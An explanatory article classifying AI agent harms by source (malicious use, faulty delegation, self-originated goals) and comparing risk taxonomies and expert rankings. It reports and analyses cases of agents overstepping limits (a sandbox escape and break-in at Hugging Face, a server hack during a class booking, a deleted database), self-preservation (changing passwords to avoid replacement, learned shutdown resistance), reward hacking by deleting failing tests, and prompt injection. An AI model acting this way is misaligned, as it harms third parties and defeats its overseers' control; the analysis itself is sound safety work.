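# Sorting AI agent harms by source: malicious use, faulty delegation and agents' own goals

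## What an AI agent is, and what avoidance, defence and remedy mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans a task and carries it out using tools such as a web browser, program code, an email account or a means of payment, with limited supervision at each step. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and buy things. Because agents act, they can also cause damage. A person may have intended the damage, someone may have assigned an innocent task badly, the agent may have carried it out badly, or the agent may have pursued an aim that nobody gave it. Only some protections depend on the cause. A criminal penalty requires somebody to punish, for example, but a backup copy can restore a deleted file whatever the reason for the deletion.

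### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot replies to a message, and the person reading the reply decides what to do with it. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), written for ordinary chatbot users, describes agents, by contrast, as systems that plan actions, use tools and pursue goals over many steps. It describes an agent as having a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) at its core, surrounded by memory, search engines and other software, which engineers call "scaffolding". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the example of Manus, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

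A more exact test is who decides the sequence of steps. Under the definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model chooses which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is under way. An agent doing a financial analyst's work might query a database, fetch market data from an outside service, run a calculation and email the result, all without a programmer having written that sequence beforehand. Nobody can therefore judge a step in isolation. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it is a serious breach if the agent has just opened a confidential client file.

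The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares the confusion to that in privacy law, where the legal scholar Daniel Solove called privacy "a concept in disarray". Agents are hard to define partly because systems differ by degree in how much they can reach and how long they run without a check. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) therefore treat agency as a spectrum in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They also describe an effect of agents that depends little on how capable any one agent is. Large projects used to need many people, and the friction between their different knowledge and temperaments gave them chances to notice a mistake or object to a bad plan. Using many agents instead removes much of that friction, whether the person directing them is a fraudster or a well-meaning manager with a poor idea.

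### Developer, operator and user

Parties in at least three roles influence what an agent does. The developer builds the model. The operator deploys the agent and sets its tools and permissions. The user gives it the task. Suppose a travel company pays an AI laboratory for access to a model, connects the model to its booking system and its customers' stored payment cards, and lets a customer ask for a cheap flight to Lisbon. The laboratory is the developer, the travel company is the operator, and the customer is the user. One party may fill all three roles, as when a laboratory's engineers run their own agent on their own code.

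Writers divide the roles differently. Bengio and colleagues count as a developer any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which could include the travel company too. Simons and colleagues single out the companies that deploy agents, many of which have never trained a model, and argue that AI governance research has focused too exclusively on the leading laboratories. The deploying company chooses which uses to encourage, how much the agent does on its own by default and which safeguards to include.

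*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as the entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request. In systems with several agents, the user is often another agent, so anyone who wants to know what was intended has to trace the requests back to a human.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents do not fit commentators' earlier view of generative AI as a tool whose harm depends on the user. Its first reason is that an agent is an actor with skills of its own. Its second is that the developer is a third party, which the traditional relation between an agent and the person who instructs it does not include.

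### Three sources of harm

Malicious use is harm that a person intended and used an agent to cause. For example, a man tells an agent to collect pensioners' email addresses and write to each pensioner in the name of their bank, and the agent does exactly what he wants.

Faulty delegation is harm that occurs when someone gives an agent an innocent task but specifies it badly or grants too much access, or when the agent misunderstands or bungles the task. For example, a woman asks an agent to clear old files off a full laptop, and it deletes the only copies of her children's photographs. She may have been vague about what counted as old, she may have given the agent access to a folder it didn't need, or the agent may have ignored a clear instruction. All three cases are faulty delegation, but they need different fixes.

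A self-originated goal is an aim that steers an agent's actions although nobody gave the agent that aim and its task did not call for it. Suppose a shopkeeper uses an agent to order stock every week. When she arranges to replace it with a rival product, the agent changes the shop's passwords so that it will keep running. Nobody asked it to stay in operation, and ordering stock does not require it to. The term means only that the agent's behaviour keeps tending towards such a result, and does not imply that the agent is conscious or wants anything in the way a person does.

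Other classifications group these harms differently. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, classify both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

### The adaptation framework

Much work on AI safety tries to make AI systems less dangerous or to keep dangerous ones out of circulation. Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves, Heim and Anderljung (2024) proposed a framework for what society can do once a capability is already available. It follows a causal chain of five stages: development, when a developer creates an AI system; diffusion, when the system becomes available to more people; use, when someone or something uses it in a potentially harmful way; initial harm, when that use causes immediate damage; and impact, when the damage has wider consequences.

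Measures at the first two stages change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Training a model to refuse malicious requests is one, and restricting access to it is another. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It leaves the capability as it is and works on the rest of the chain, through three kinds of intervention:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely.
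- Defence comes after the use has begun and stops it from doing the initial harm, or makes that harm less severe.
- Remedy comes after the initial harm and limits what follows from it.

Bernardi's later essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives three reasons for not relying on the first two stages alone. First, better hardware and algorithms make capable systems cheaper to build, so the number of developers to watch keeps growing. Second, safeguards inside models fail, and people can remove them from models whose parameters anyone can download. Third, most capabilities have both good and bad uses. A system that finds software flaws, for example, is as useful to defenders as to attackers, so restricting it hinders both.

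The essay compares the approach to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build flood defences, and to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept rising and cars did not get slower. Bernardi credits seat belts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The road safety comparison is slightly loose, since airbags change the car itself, but cars kept their dangerous capability, speed, and people adapted to it.

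### Spear phishing through the three stages

Spear phishing is fraud that uses messages written for a particular victim, such as an email that mentions a real colleague and a real invoice. Bernardi imagines an AI system that could automate most of this work and asks how a society might prepare for its release.

| Stage | What happens | Where people can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a system that can write and send convincing personal emails | Changing the capability |
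| Diffusion | Scammers gain access to the system | Restricting access |
| Use | A scammer sets it to work on a list of targets | Avoidance |
| Initial harm | A recipient gives away a password | Defence |
| Impact | The scammer empties the recipient's account | Remedy |

Avoidance here could mean passing and visibly enforcing laws against the practice, or detecting misuse better, so that scammers are more likely to be punished. Defence begins once the emails are sent. Better spam filters stop some of them, and people who know they might receive such an email check the rest more carefully. Remedy comes after a password is stolen, when insurance or a compensation scheme can take on some or all of the victim's financial loss, even if the thief never pays anything back.

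The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the average loss from each success. If scammers send 100,000 emails a month, one in a thousand succeeds and each success takes $2,000, the expected monthly loss is $200,000. Avoidance that halves the attempts reduces this to $100,000. Defence that also halves the success rate reduces it to $50,000, and remedy that halves the loss left with each victim reduces it to $25,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the scammers deterred by a law may be the clumsy ones whose emails the filter would have caught anyway.

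*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example of how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, separates the same quantities. Safeguards on an AI system raise the effort a wrongdoer needs to get round them. Societal measures reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm a successful attempt does.

### Use without a wrongdoer

The 2024 framework includes harms without an obvious culprit, although the word "use" seems to suggest that there will always be one, as there is in spear phishing. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi describes avoidance as stopping misuse or making accidental harm less likely. In one threat the framework works through, companies, governments and armies hand over decisions to AI systems without ill will, because the systems look efficient, until people no longer effectively oversee decisions of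 great consequence. The framework's five authors acknowledge in a footnote that some cases of loss of control may involve no user.

The chain covers malicious use, faulty delegation and self-originated goals, but it does not separate them, and the spear-phishing example shows why that might matter. Both of the example's suggestions for avoidance, enforcing laws and raising the chance of punishment, deter someone who is considering a crime. Suppose instead that a company asks its agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent misreads the customer list and demands money from 5,000 people who owe nothing. A spam filter may still catch the messages, and the company can still refund those who paid. But a law against fraud would not have prevented the mistake, because nobody at the company was considering fraud. Clearer instructions might have prevented it, or a rule that a person checks the first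 ten messages before the rest go out.

Now suppose an agent sends phishing emails to pursue its own aim. The filter and the refund still help somewhat. There is still no human plan to deter, though an operator who fears a lawsuit may watch its agents more closely. Clearer instructions may not help much if the aim did not come from them.

Defence and remedy, like avoidance, depend partly on the source of a harm. A scammer whose emails are blocked by a filter will rewrite them, and an agent with a persistent aim might do the same, but an agent that has mixed up a list won't try to get past the filter. Restoring a system is also easier when no person or agent is trying to keep it broken. When the harm comes from an agent's own goals, it is hard even to separate adaptation from changing the AI system, because the framework's defences against loss of control include heavy investment in making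 AI systems act as people wish, which is work on the systems themselves.

### How the framework has spread

Bernardi's essay emphasises resilience, by which he means a society's capacity to keep adapting. To build it, people identify and assess a risk, look for suitable responses, put them into practice and start again. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws on the 2024 paper to explain how AI might lead to a shock, and offers indicators of how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope and adapt. Simons and colleagues adapted those indicators to measure what a company contributes, and tried them on Microsoft's public documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bernardi in calling for companies and governments to work on resilience at the same time.

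The vocabulary has changed, and Bengio and colleagues use "adaptation" for only one of four kinds of resilience measure. The four kinds help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. They count requiring a second proof of identity at login as resistance, but in the spear-phishing chain it would be remedy, because it limits what a thief can do with a password that the victim has already given away. They also report that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work against AI risks.

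Funding for resilience has come before the evidence for it. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its programme includes research on models that deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design, much of which would count as safeguarding the model in Bernardi's essay. Simons and colleagues worry that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust to it. These researchers use the word in a way that puts part of the burden back on the companies that deploy agents.

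## How the three sources compare with other classifications of AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, brings together 74 frameworks containing 1,725 AI risks, most of which fit into 24 types. The frameworks differ largely because people made them for different decisions. A laboratory planning its safety research needs different categories from a government ranking threats, or from a hospital trying to identify whose agent keeps flooding its website with requests. Malicious use, faulty delegation and self-originated goals are categories for choosing protections, and another classification may suit other decisions better.

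### Four test cases

Four cases bring out the differences:

- A group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Who Owns This Agent?*, a paper on tracing agents to the people who deploy them.
- A coding agent doing routine work deleted a table from a company's live database. One of the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues repeated this story, which had circulated on social media.
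- In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They apparently did it to do better on the test.
- In an invented case, the owners of several petrol stations each tell an agent to set prices for the highest profit. The agents learn to keep prices high together, although no owner asked for collusion.

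### Whose intention counts

Chocron and colleagues sort harms by the operator's intention. Harm is intentional if the operator uses the agent to cause or assist it, and unintentional if the operator did not seek it. They make this distinction because they want to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. The operator's intention affects how robust an investigator's planted marker must be, since a malicious operator will try to remove it and a benign operator has no reason to.

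Their broad unintentional category includes tasks that the operator set up badly, agents that pursue a goal too hard, agents whose objectives have drifted from their assignment, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something the agent reads redirect it. For example, a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work, and sends so many that it harasses the customers. Prompt injection fits the category less well because someone other than the operator intended the harm. This matters little for tracing the agent to its operator, but punishing the person responsible would also require finding the attacker.

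In the MIT repository, researchers code each risk by entity, intent and timing. The entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. Intent, which an AI system can have too, records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the harm comes before or after deployment. Each code also has an "other" option. People can use the codes to search and compare risks from frameworks that use very different vocabularies.

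Entity and intent give four main combinations, which correspond roughly to the three sources. Intentional action by a human is malicious use. Intentional action by an AI is close to the category of agents' own goals, but it also includes an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its assigned job. Faulty delegation covers both unintentional combinations, in which a human gives a vague instruction or an AI misreads a clear one. The repository's finer distinction helps someone repairing a faulty delegation decide whether to rewrite the instruction or replace the agent.

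### What the AI knew

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from causing harm serious enough to damage humanity significantly. They group risks by the kind of protection that would work against them:

- In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
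- In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that its actions will have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, when changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

Misuse, misalignment and mistakes differ in who the adversary is and what the AI knew. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it. This is a mistake if the agent did not know the line needed maintenance, but misalignment if it knew what would happen and that its developer would not want it.

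Google DeepMind's researchers base their protections on who the adversary is. If a user is hostile, they would restrict access to dangerous capabilities and monitor attempts to reach them. If the AI itself is hostile, they would first try to train it better, then limit what it can reach and watch what it does, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. They set mistakes aside because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, and that testing, gradual release and other ordinary safety engineering can reduce the risk further. They also set aside structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily create.

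It is hard to establish what an AI system knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include what a model learned in training as an instinctive bias, or even as a sincere belief that some harmful action is good. Under this definition, misalignment covers more than goals an agent forms itself. An AI that gives confident answers it knows to be false is misaligned, even if its only aim is to please the person who asked.

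Misuse is narrower than malicious use because it covers only uses the developer objects to. A gang that trains its own model to commit fraud is itself the developer, so the fraud is malicious use but not misuse. This boundary makes sense for a company deciding how to guard its own models, but a police force would need a category that includes the gang.

Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are not a strict categorisation, because they overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company. In such mixed cases, the researchers would start with the protections against both misuse and misalignment.

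### Harm without a single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that misuse and accident were not enough as categories. People who use only those two tend to focus on the last step before the harm, where somebody misused a system or a system failed, and to look for solutions there too. To give policymakers more places to intervene, Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that influence what people do with a technology long before anything goes wrong. For instance, a government that sees a rival automating its early-warning radar may feel it has to automate its own before the system is reliable. Dafoe also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, which keeps structural risk as a separate area.

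The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. One can sort most harms by asking whether somebody intended the harm, a system failed, or the harm follows from society's wide use of AI even when each system works. The systemic risks the report discusses at length are effects on employment and on human autonomy. It summarises scientific evidence for governments, and its broad category of malfunctions suits that purpose because researchers study both unreliable systems and loss of control by testing how AI systems behave. A company choosing protections would have to separate unreliability from loss of control.

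### The cases side by side

Chocron and colleagues themselves call the espionage campaign intentional and the Hugging Face break-in unintentional. The other entries below come from applying each classification's definitions to the cases.

| Classification | Espionage campaign | Deleted database | Hugging Face break-in | Pricing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources | Malicious use | Faulty delegation | Faulty delegation or self-originated goal | No clear place |
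| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake, or misalignment if the agent knew | Misalignment if the agents knew, otherwise mistake | Structural risk, if no single change would have prevented it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI or human, unintentional, after deployment | AI, probably intentional, during a test | AI, intent unclear, after deployment |
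| Chocron and colleagues | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |

All the classifications give the same result for the espionage campaign. When a person clearly meant to do harm, it makes little difference which classification an investigator uses.

The deleted database is harder to classify. Suppose the agent had read an instruction not to touch the live database and deleted the table anyway. Shah and colleagues could call this misalignment, because the agent knew it was acting against people's wishes, and they would respond with better training and oversight of the model. Sorted by source, it is still faulty delegation, because the agent deleted the table to get its assigned work done. The obvious response is to remove the agent's permission to delete anything in the live database. The company that lost its data can do this the same day, but it usually can't retrain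 someone else's model. A developer that hears of many such deletions should probably worry about the training as well.

The classifications differ most on the Hugging Face break-in. Chocron and colleagues count it as unintentional because OpenAI did not want it, but under the MIT repository's codes it was probably intentional, because the agents presumably expected to get in. Both descriptions are correct, and they suggest different investigations. Someone interested in OpenAI's intention would ask how the agents got out of the sandbox, and might be satisfied once OpenAI had repaired it. Someone interested in the agents' aims would also ask whether they would attack a company in other circumstances, and might keep them off other work until there was an answer. The break-in is a borderline case between faulty delegation and a self-originated goal, because the agents had been told to do well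 on the test but not to attack anyone.

The repository's timing code also highlights that the agents attacked an outside company during a test, a fact the other classifications leave out. A developer that thinks the danger begins at release may put its best safeguards around the finished product and too few around the testing.

The disagreement affects who should act on the pricing agents. If the problem is structural, it should probably go to a competition authority, which can look at the whole market. But whether the case meets Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk can depend on the number of petrol stations. If there were only two and one agent went back to competing, the other station would lose customers and probably have to cut its prices too. Changing one system would then have prevented the harm, so the case would not be structural. If there were twenty, one cheap station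 might have too few pumps to affect the rest, and the case would be structural.

When the actions of many agents combine to cause harm, the operator's intention is little help in classifying it, because each agent's owner gave only an ordinary instruction to make money. Sorting by source has a similar difficulty. One could call each instruction badly specified and count the harm as faulty delegation, but no owner has much reason to change their instruction alone. Harms of this kind may need a fourth category.

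### How 272 experts ranked the risks

A classification doesn't show which risks deserve the most attention. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge this for the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

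Each expert rated the severity of only the types of risk they knew about, so the number of experts per type ranged from 34 to 163. For each type, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no additional precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

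The type closest to a self-originated goal, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", was outside the top five both for average severity without additional precautions and when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that concerned them most. The five types with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among the experts' choices, with 26.8% selecting it.

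However, average severity doesn't show how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at 9% with practical precautions, 8 percentage points lower than without them. That implies a chance of about 17% without precautions, well above the 12.8% for false information, even though false information had a higher average severity. The experts seem to have thought such a catastrophe fairly likely, but expected milder harm if it didn't happen. Saeri and colleagues also found more disagreement about this type of risk than about risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime.

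The repository's risk types do not match the three sources, so the ranking does not show that the experts feared malicious use more than AI's own goals. The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, but that type covers mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or a simple failure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists misalignment among the ways dangerous capabilities could cause mass harm. The rating may therefore partly reflect the experts' worry about AI's own goals.

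The participants also disagreed about whether "AI pursuing its own goals" made sense as a category. In the third round, the researchers showed them an AI-generated summary of earlier comments. It quoted an expert who blamed "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another participant doubted that AI tools were yet advanced enough to create goals.

One expert replied that the objection took too human a view of agency, and gave the deleted database as a counterexample. On this account, the agent was following a checklist it had written to do what people had asked. The expert regarded the checklist item as the AI's goal, and thought it conflicted with people's goals because the agent had destroyed something they wanted to keep. Another expert expected many narrow agents, each trying to maximise something like profit or user engagement, to cause a lot of smaller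 harms. This expert thought that more likely within five years than a single superintelligent system.

Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". The sceptics have a good point against anyone who claims that an AI system wants things as a person does, but a definition based on the system's behaviour does not require that claim. The expert with the checklist uses the word too broadly to help in choosing protections. Nearly every agent divides its work into steps, and if each step counts as a separate goal, almost any faulty delegation would be classified as a case of self-originated goals. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to look for an aim that might reappear in the agent's other work.

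The percentages should be read with some caution. The experts know about AI risk but have no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for an AI risk survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. The last round took place about eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, which might have changed some answers.

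### Severity, victims and the choice of protection

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work or how easy each risk would be to reduce. Sorting harms by source helps answer these questions, because a criminal penalty can deter a fraudster but not an agent that has misread a list. If an agent keeps returning to an aim that nobody gave it, the people responsible for it need to look beyond the task where they noticed the problem.

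Sorting harms by source does not show how severe they are. Faulty delegation could lose a family's photographs or bring down a national payment system. The expert who described the deleted database guessed that the error had cost a small company perhaps thousands of dollars, and pointed out that the same error in a government database of airline passengers would cause mayhem.

Sorting harms by source also leaves out who is harmed. The Delphi panel rated the public and the users of AI as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors overall. The findings page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, links to the ratings for each sector and type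 of organisation, which can help in deciding which harms to tackle.

An organisation can use both kinds of classification. For example, the panel rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, which might lead a hospital to spend money on preventing leaks of patient records. If the hospital mainly fears thieves who use agents, it could pay for better intruder detection and report attacks to the police. If it mainly fears that its own scheduling agent will email records to the wrong clinic, it could remove the agent's access to records the agent doesn't need, which would cost very little.

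## Deciding borderline cases

Three questions, asked in this order, sort most harms by source:

1. Did any person want this outcome? If someone did, the harm is malicious use.
2. If nobody did, did the agent's act serve the task as a reasonable reader would understand it? If it did, the harm is faulty delegation, and the fault is in the task or in the access that came with it.
3. If it did not, did the agent make an error of skill or understanding, or did it steer towards an aim of another kind? An error is faulty delegation. An aim that nobody gave the agent is a self-originated goal.

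In the question about what people wanted, the outcome means the harm itself. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) repeats a hypothetical case in which a student asks an agent how to avoid a boring lecture, and the agent calls in a bomb threat. This is not malicious use, because the student wanted to miss the lecture but nobody wanted a bomb scare. Someone other than the user may also have wanted the harm. In another of their examples, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but chooses the same item at $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. This is a mild case of malicious use because the company wanted the buyer to pay more, though the buyer might suspect the agent of having aims of its own.

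The idea of a reasonable reader has a parallel in the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Nobody can list everything an assistant may do, so the law gives a human agent implied authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the job to need. Riedl and Desai describe someone who has to send a document overnight for no more than $100. Choosing a courier at $95 over the post office at $75 is reasonable if the post has been unreliable, but spending $150 is not. Nobody can authorise an agent to break the law, so a reasonable reader would not take an ordinary errand to include a crime. The comparison is limited because a person who overspends may have to pay the difference, but software can't.

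Reasonable readers will sometimes disagree about a case. In one real example, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Most people would not accept that price, but someone who badly needed eggs during a shortage might. Either way, the label is faulty delegation, which covers both bad instructions and misreadings of good ones.

### The class booking

A harder, hypothetical case comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened to study who should bear the loss when agents cause damage. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that operates a computer much as a person would. With each task, she tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action, such as buying something or opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

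Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her personal details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider, but the service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the provider's servers to get them. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. Before the hack, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the step was high-impact and that it would normally consult Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

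Nobody wanted the hack, and no reasonable reader would think that booking a class includes breaking into a server. The label therefore depends on whether the agent made a mistake or had a different kind of aim.

There is a good argument for classing this case as faulty delegation. The agent took every step in order to make the booking, and Alice had already let it use the document it was after. Her instruction did not cover what to do if she could not answer. On this reading, the agent handled that gap very badly, valuing a place in a class above the security of a company's servers. A rule to give up whenever Alice is unavailable might have prevented the hack.

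The argument that the agent acted on a goal of its own starts from its written reasoning, which shows that it recognised the hack as the kind of action Alice wanted to approve and went ahead anyway. In IMDA's words, it "expressly disregarded or deprioritised" her instruction. IMDA adds that any weakness in Alice's wording may therefore be irrelevant, because the agent would probably have ignored better wording too. Her request to be asked was part of the task, and an agent that disregards part of its task might be following an aim that nobody gave it, such as finishing the job whatever anyone has forbidden.

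On the facts IMDA gives, faulty delegation is the better label. The agent disobeyed Alice, but it did so to get the result she had asked for, and the booking is enough to explain everything it did. Investigators could settle the matter by rerunning the agent in a copy of the situation where breaking into the server can't help with the booking, because the class is already full or the details are available elsewhere. If the agent leaves the server alone, the booking was its aim. If it breaks in anyway, or books the class and then uses its stolen access to look for more, it has an aim that the booking doesn't explain.

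Running the case again with Alice awake would test whether the agent gave its real reason for not asking her. If it hacks the server even when she can answer, that reason was false, but the agent may still have been trying to book the class.

Calling the case faulty delegation does not mean Alice was at fault. The companies that built the model and the assistant had far more influence than she did over how reliably the agent follows instructions.

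### Whether an agent can have a goal of its own

These reruns rely on a functional view of goals, in which a goal is whatever best explains and predicts an agent's behaviour when circumstances change. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) traces one version of this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that a system has goals and beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it does. For example, people can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without looking at its code or deciding whether it has a mind.

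Later researchers made the functional view easier to test. Lee and McShea measure whether a system returns to its course after a disturbance and whether it reaches the same end from different starting points. Cohen and Levesque add that an agent should keep a goal until it succeeds or recognises that success is impossible, and then drop it. If Alice's agent only wants the booking, it should leave the server alone once it learns that the class is full.

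A goal can persist in this sense even if the model doesn't store it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* reports evidence that a language model repeatedly infers its goal from the text in its context. If so, small changes to that text could change the goal, so it is worth trying several wordings before concluding that an agent has a lasting goal.

Others think that every goal traces back to human choices. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, argues roughly that whatever an agent does traces back to a human or a company. People choose the training data, the behaviour to reward, the tools and the instructions. One participant in the Delphi survey made a similar objection. On this view, talk of an agent's "own" goals is imprecise and may even serve as an excuse for the company that built it.

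The same opinion piece points out that nobody told Alice's agent to hack anything. The two claims are compatible, because a person can cause an aim without choosing it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent learns to resist being switched off, since an agent that is off finishes nothing. The developer caused the resistance but did not choose it, and in this limited sense the aim is the agent's own. Causing it may well be enough to make the developer pay for the damage. But nobody gave an instruction that could be withdrawn or made a plan that could be deterred, so protecting against this aim requires a different approach from protecting against one that a person assigned.

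The distinction also helps classify other aims that come from training. If a developer trains a shopping agent to push overpriced goods so that buyers overpay, the harm is malicious use. If a developer trains a customer service agent to keep people talking because it believes this helps them, and the agent then stalls customers who want to cancel, the harm is faulty delegation. The developer chose the aim and set the task badly, but did not choose the harm. An aim is self-originated only if it emerged from training without anyone choosing it.

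A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about which goal an agent has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed, either by watching its behaviour or by looking inside the model. Alice's case shows part of the difficulty. The agent would have kept trying after the document became unavailable whether its goal was to book the class, please Alice or finish every task, so someone who saw only that one night could not choose between these explanations.

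Experiments can narrow the possibilities, but rarely to one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out what it would take to identify a goal from behaviour, even in principle. The observer would have to see everything relevant and be able to design new situations for the agent. The agent would have to pursue its goal perfectly and keep exactly the same goal in those new situations. Real agents make mistakes, so they don't meet these conditions.

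The agent's beliefs also complicate the rerun. If the agent hasn't noticed that the class is full, it may hack the server because it is still trying to make the booking, so investigators would have to check that it had read the notice.

These problems make it unwise to claim to know an agent's one true goal, but operators can choose protections without knowing it. Suppose investigators rerun Alice's case 20 times with places left in the class and 20 times after the agent has confirmed that the class is full. If the agent breaks in 14 times when there are places and never when the class is full, tighter limits on how it carries out tasks are a sensible response. If it breaks in about equally often in both cases, limits written for bookings will probably not be enough, and the operator should keep the agent off other work too.

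### Prompt injection, recklessness and reward hacking

Prompt injection involves an innocent user and a malicious third party. Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her email, and a message from a stranger contains hidden text telling the agent to forward her bank statements. The stranger wanted the harm, so it is malicious use. The argument for faulty delegation is that she gave the agent a legitimate task and it failed by obeying the wrong person. Chocron and colleagues classify harms by the operator's intention, so they count such harm as unintentional, but they call the outside attacker its proximate cause.

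If a stranger's message gets an agent to send out its user's bank statements, the case should be labelled as both malicious use and faulty delegation. Police could look for the stranger, and the user or operator could stop the agent from sending bank statements to unknown addresses. But almost every fraud succeeds partly because somebody's defences were weak, so adding a second label for every weakness would soon make the sorting useless. A good test is whether the same weakness could cause harm without an attacker. An agent that obeys anything it reads could also cause harm by obeying an innocent email meant for someone else, so this weakness deserves its own label.

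Reckless deployment is faulty delegation as long as the operator doesn't want the harm, even if they could foresee it. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's server millions of queries an hour and slows it down for everyone else. The argument for calling recklessness malicious is that a fine could deter a careless operator much as it deters a criminal. Some members of IMDA's working group also suggested that anyone who develops, deploys or uses an agent may have accepted the risk, because people know that agents are unpredictable. But a careless operator who accepts a risk still doesn't want the damage, and would usually welcome a safeguard against it that a malicious operator would switch off.

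The label can change while the agent is running. If the operator learns that the queries are crippling a competitor and leaves the agent on for that reason, any harm from then on counts as malicious use.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not want. For example, a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. A reasonable reader of the instruction would not take it to allow this, because the tests were there to find faults. But the agent was still pursuing the measure the programmer set, so the harm is faulty delegation. Riedl and Desai also treat reward hacking as a result of objectives that leave out some of what people want.

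One could argue for another label because training may have given the agent a general aim of getting high scores. If the agent tries to raise a score in work where nobody has set one, that aim is self-originated. For the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator would have to check whether the agents attack anyone when they have no test to pass.

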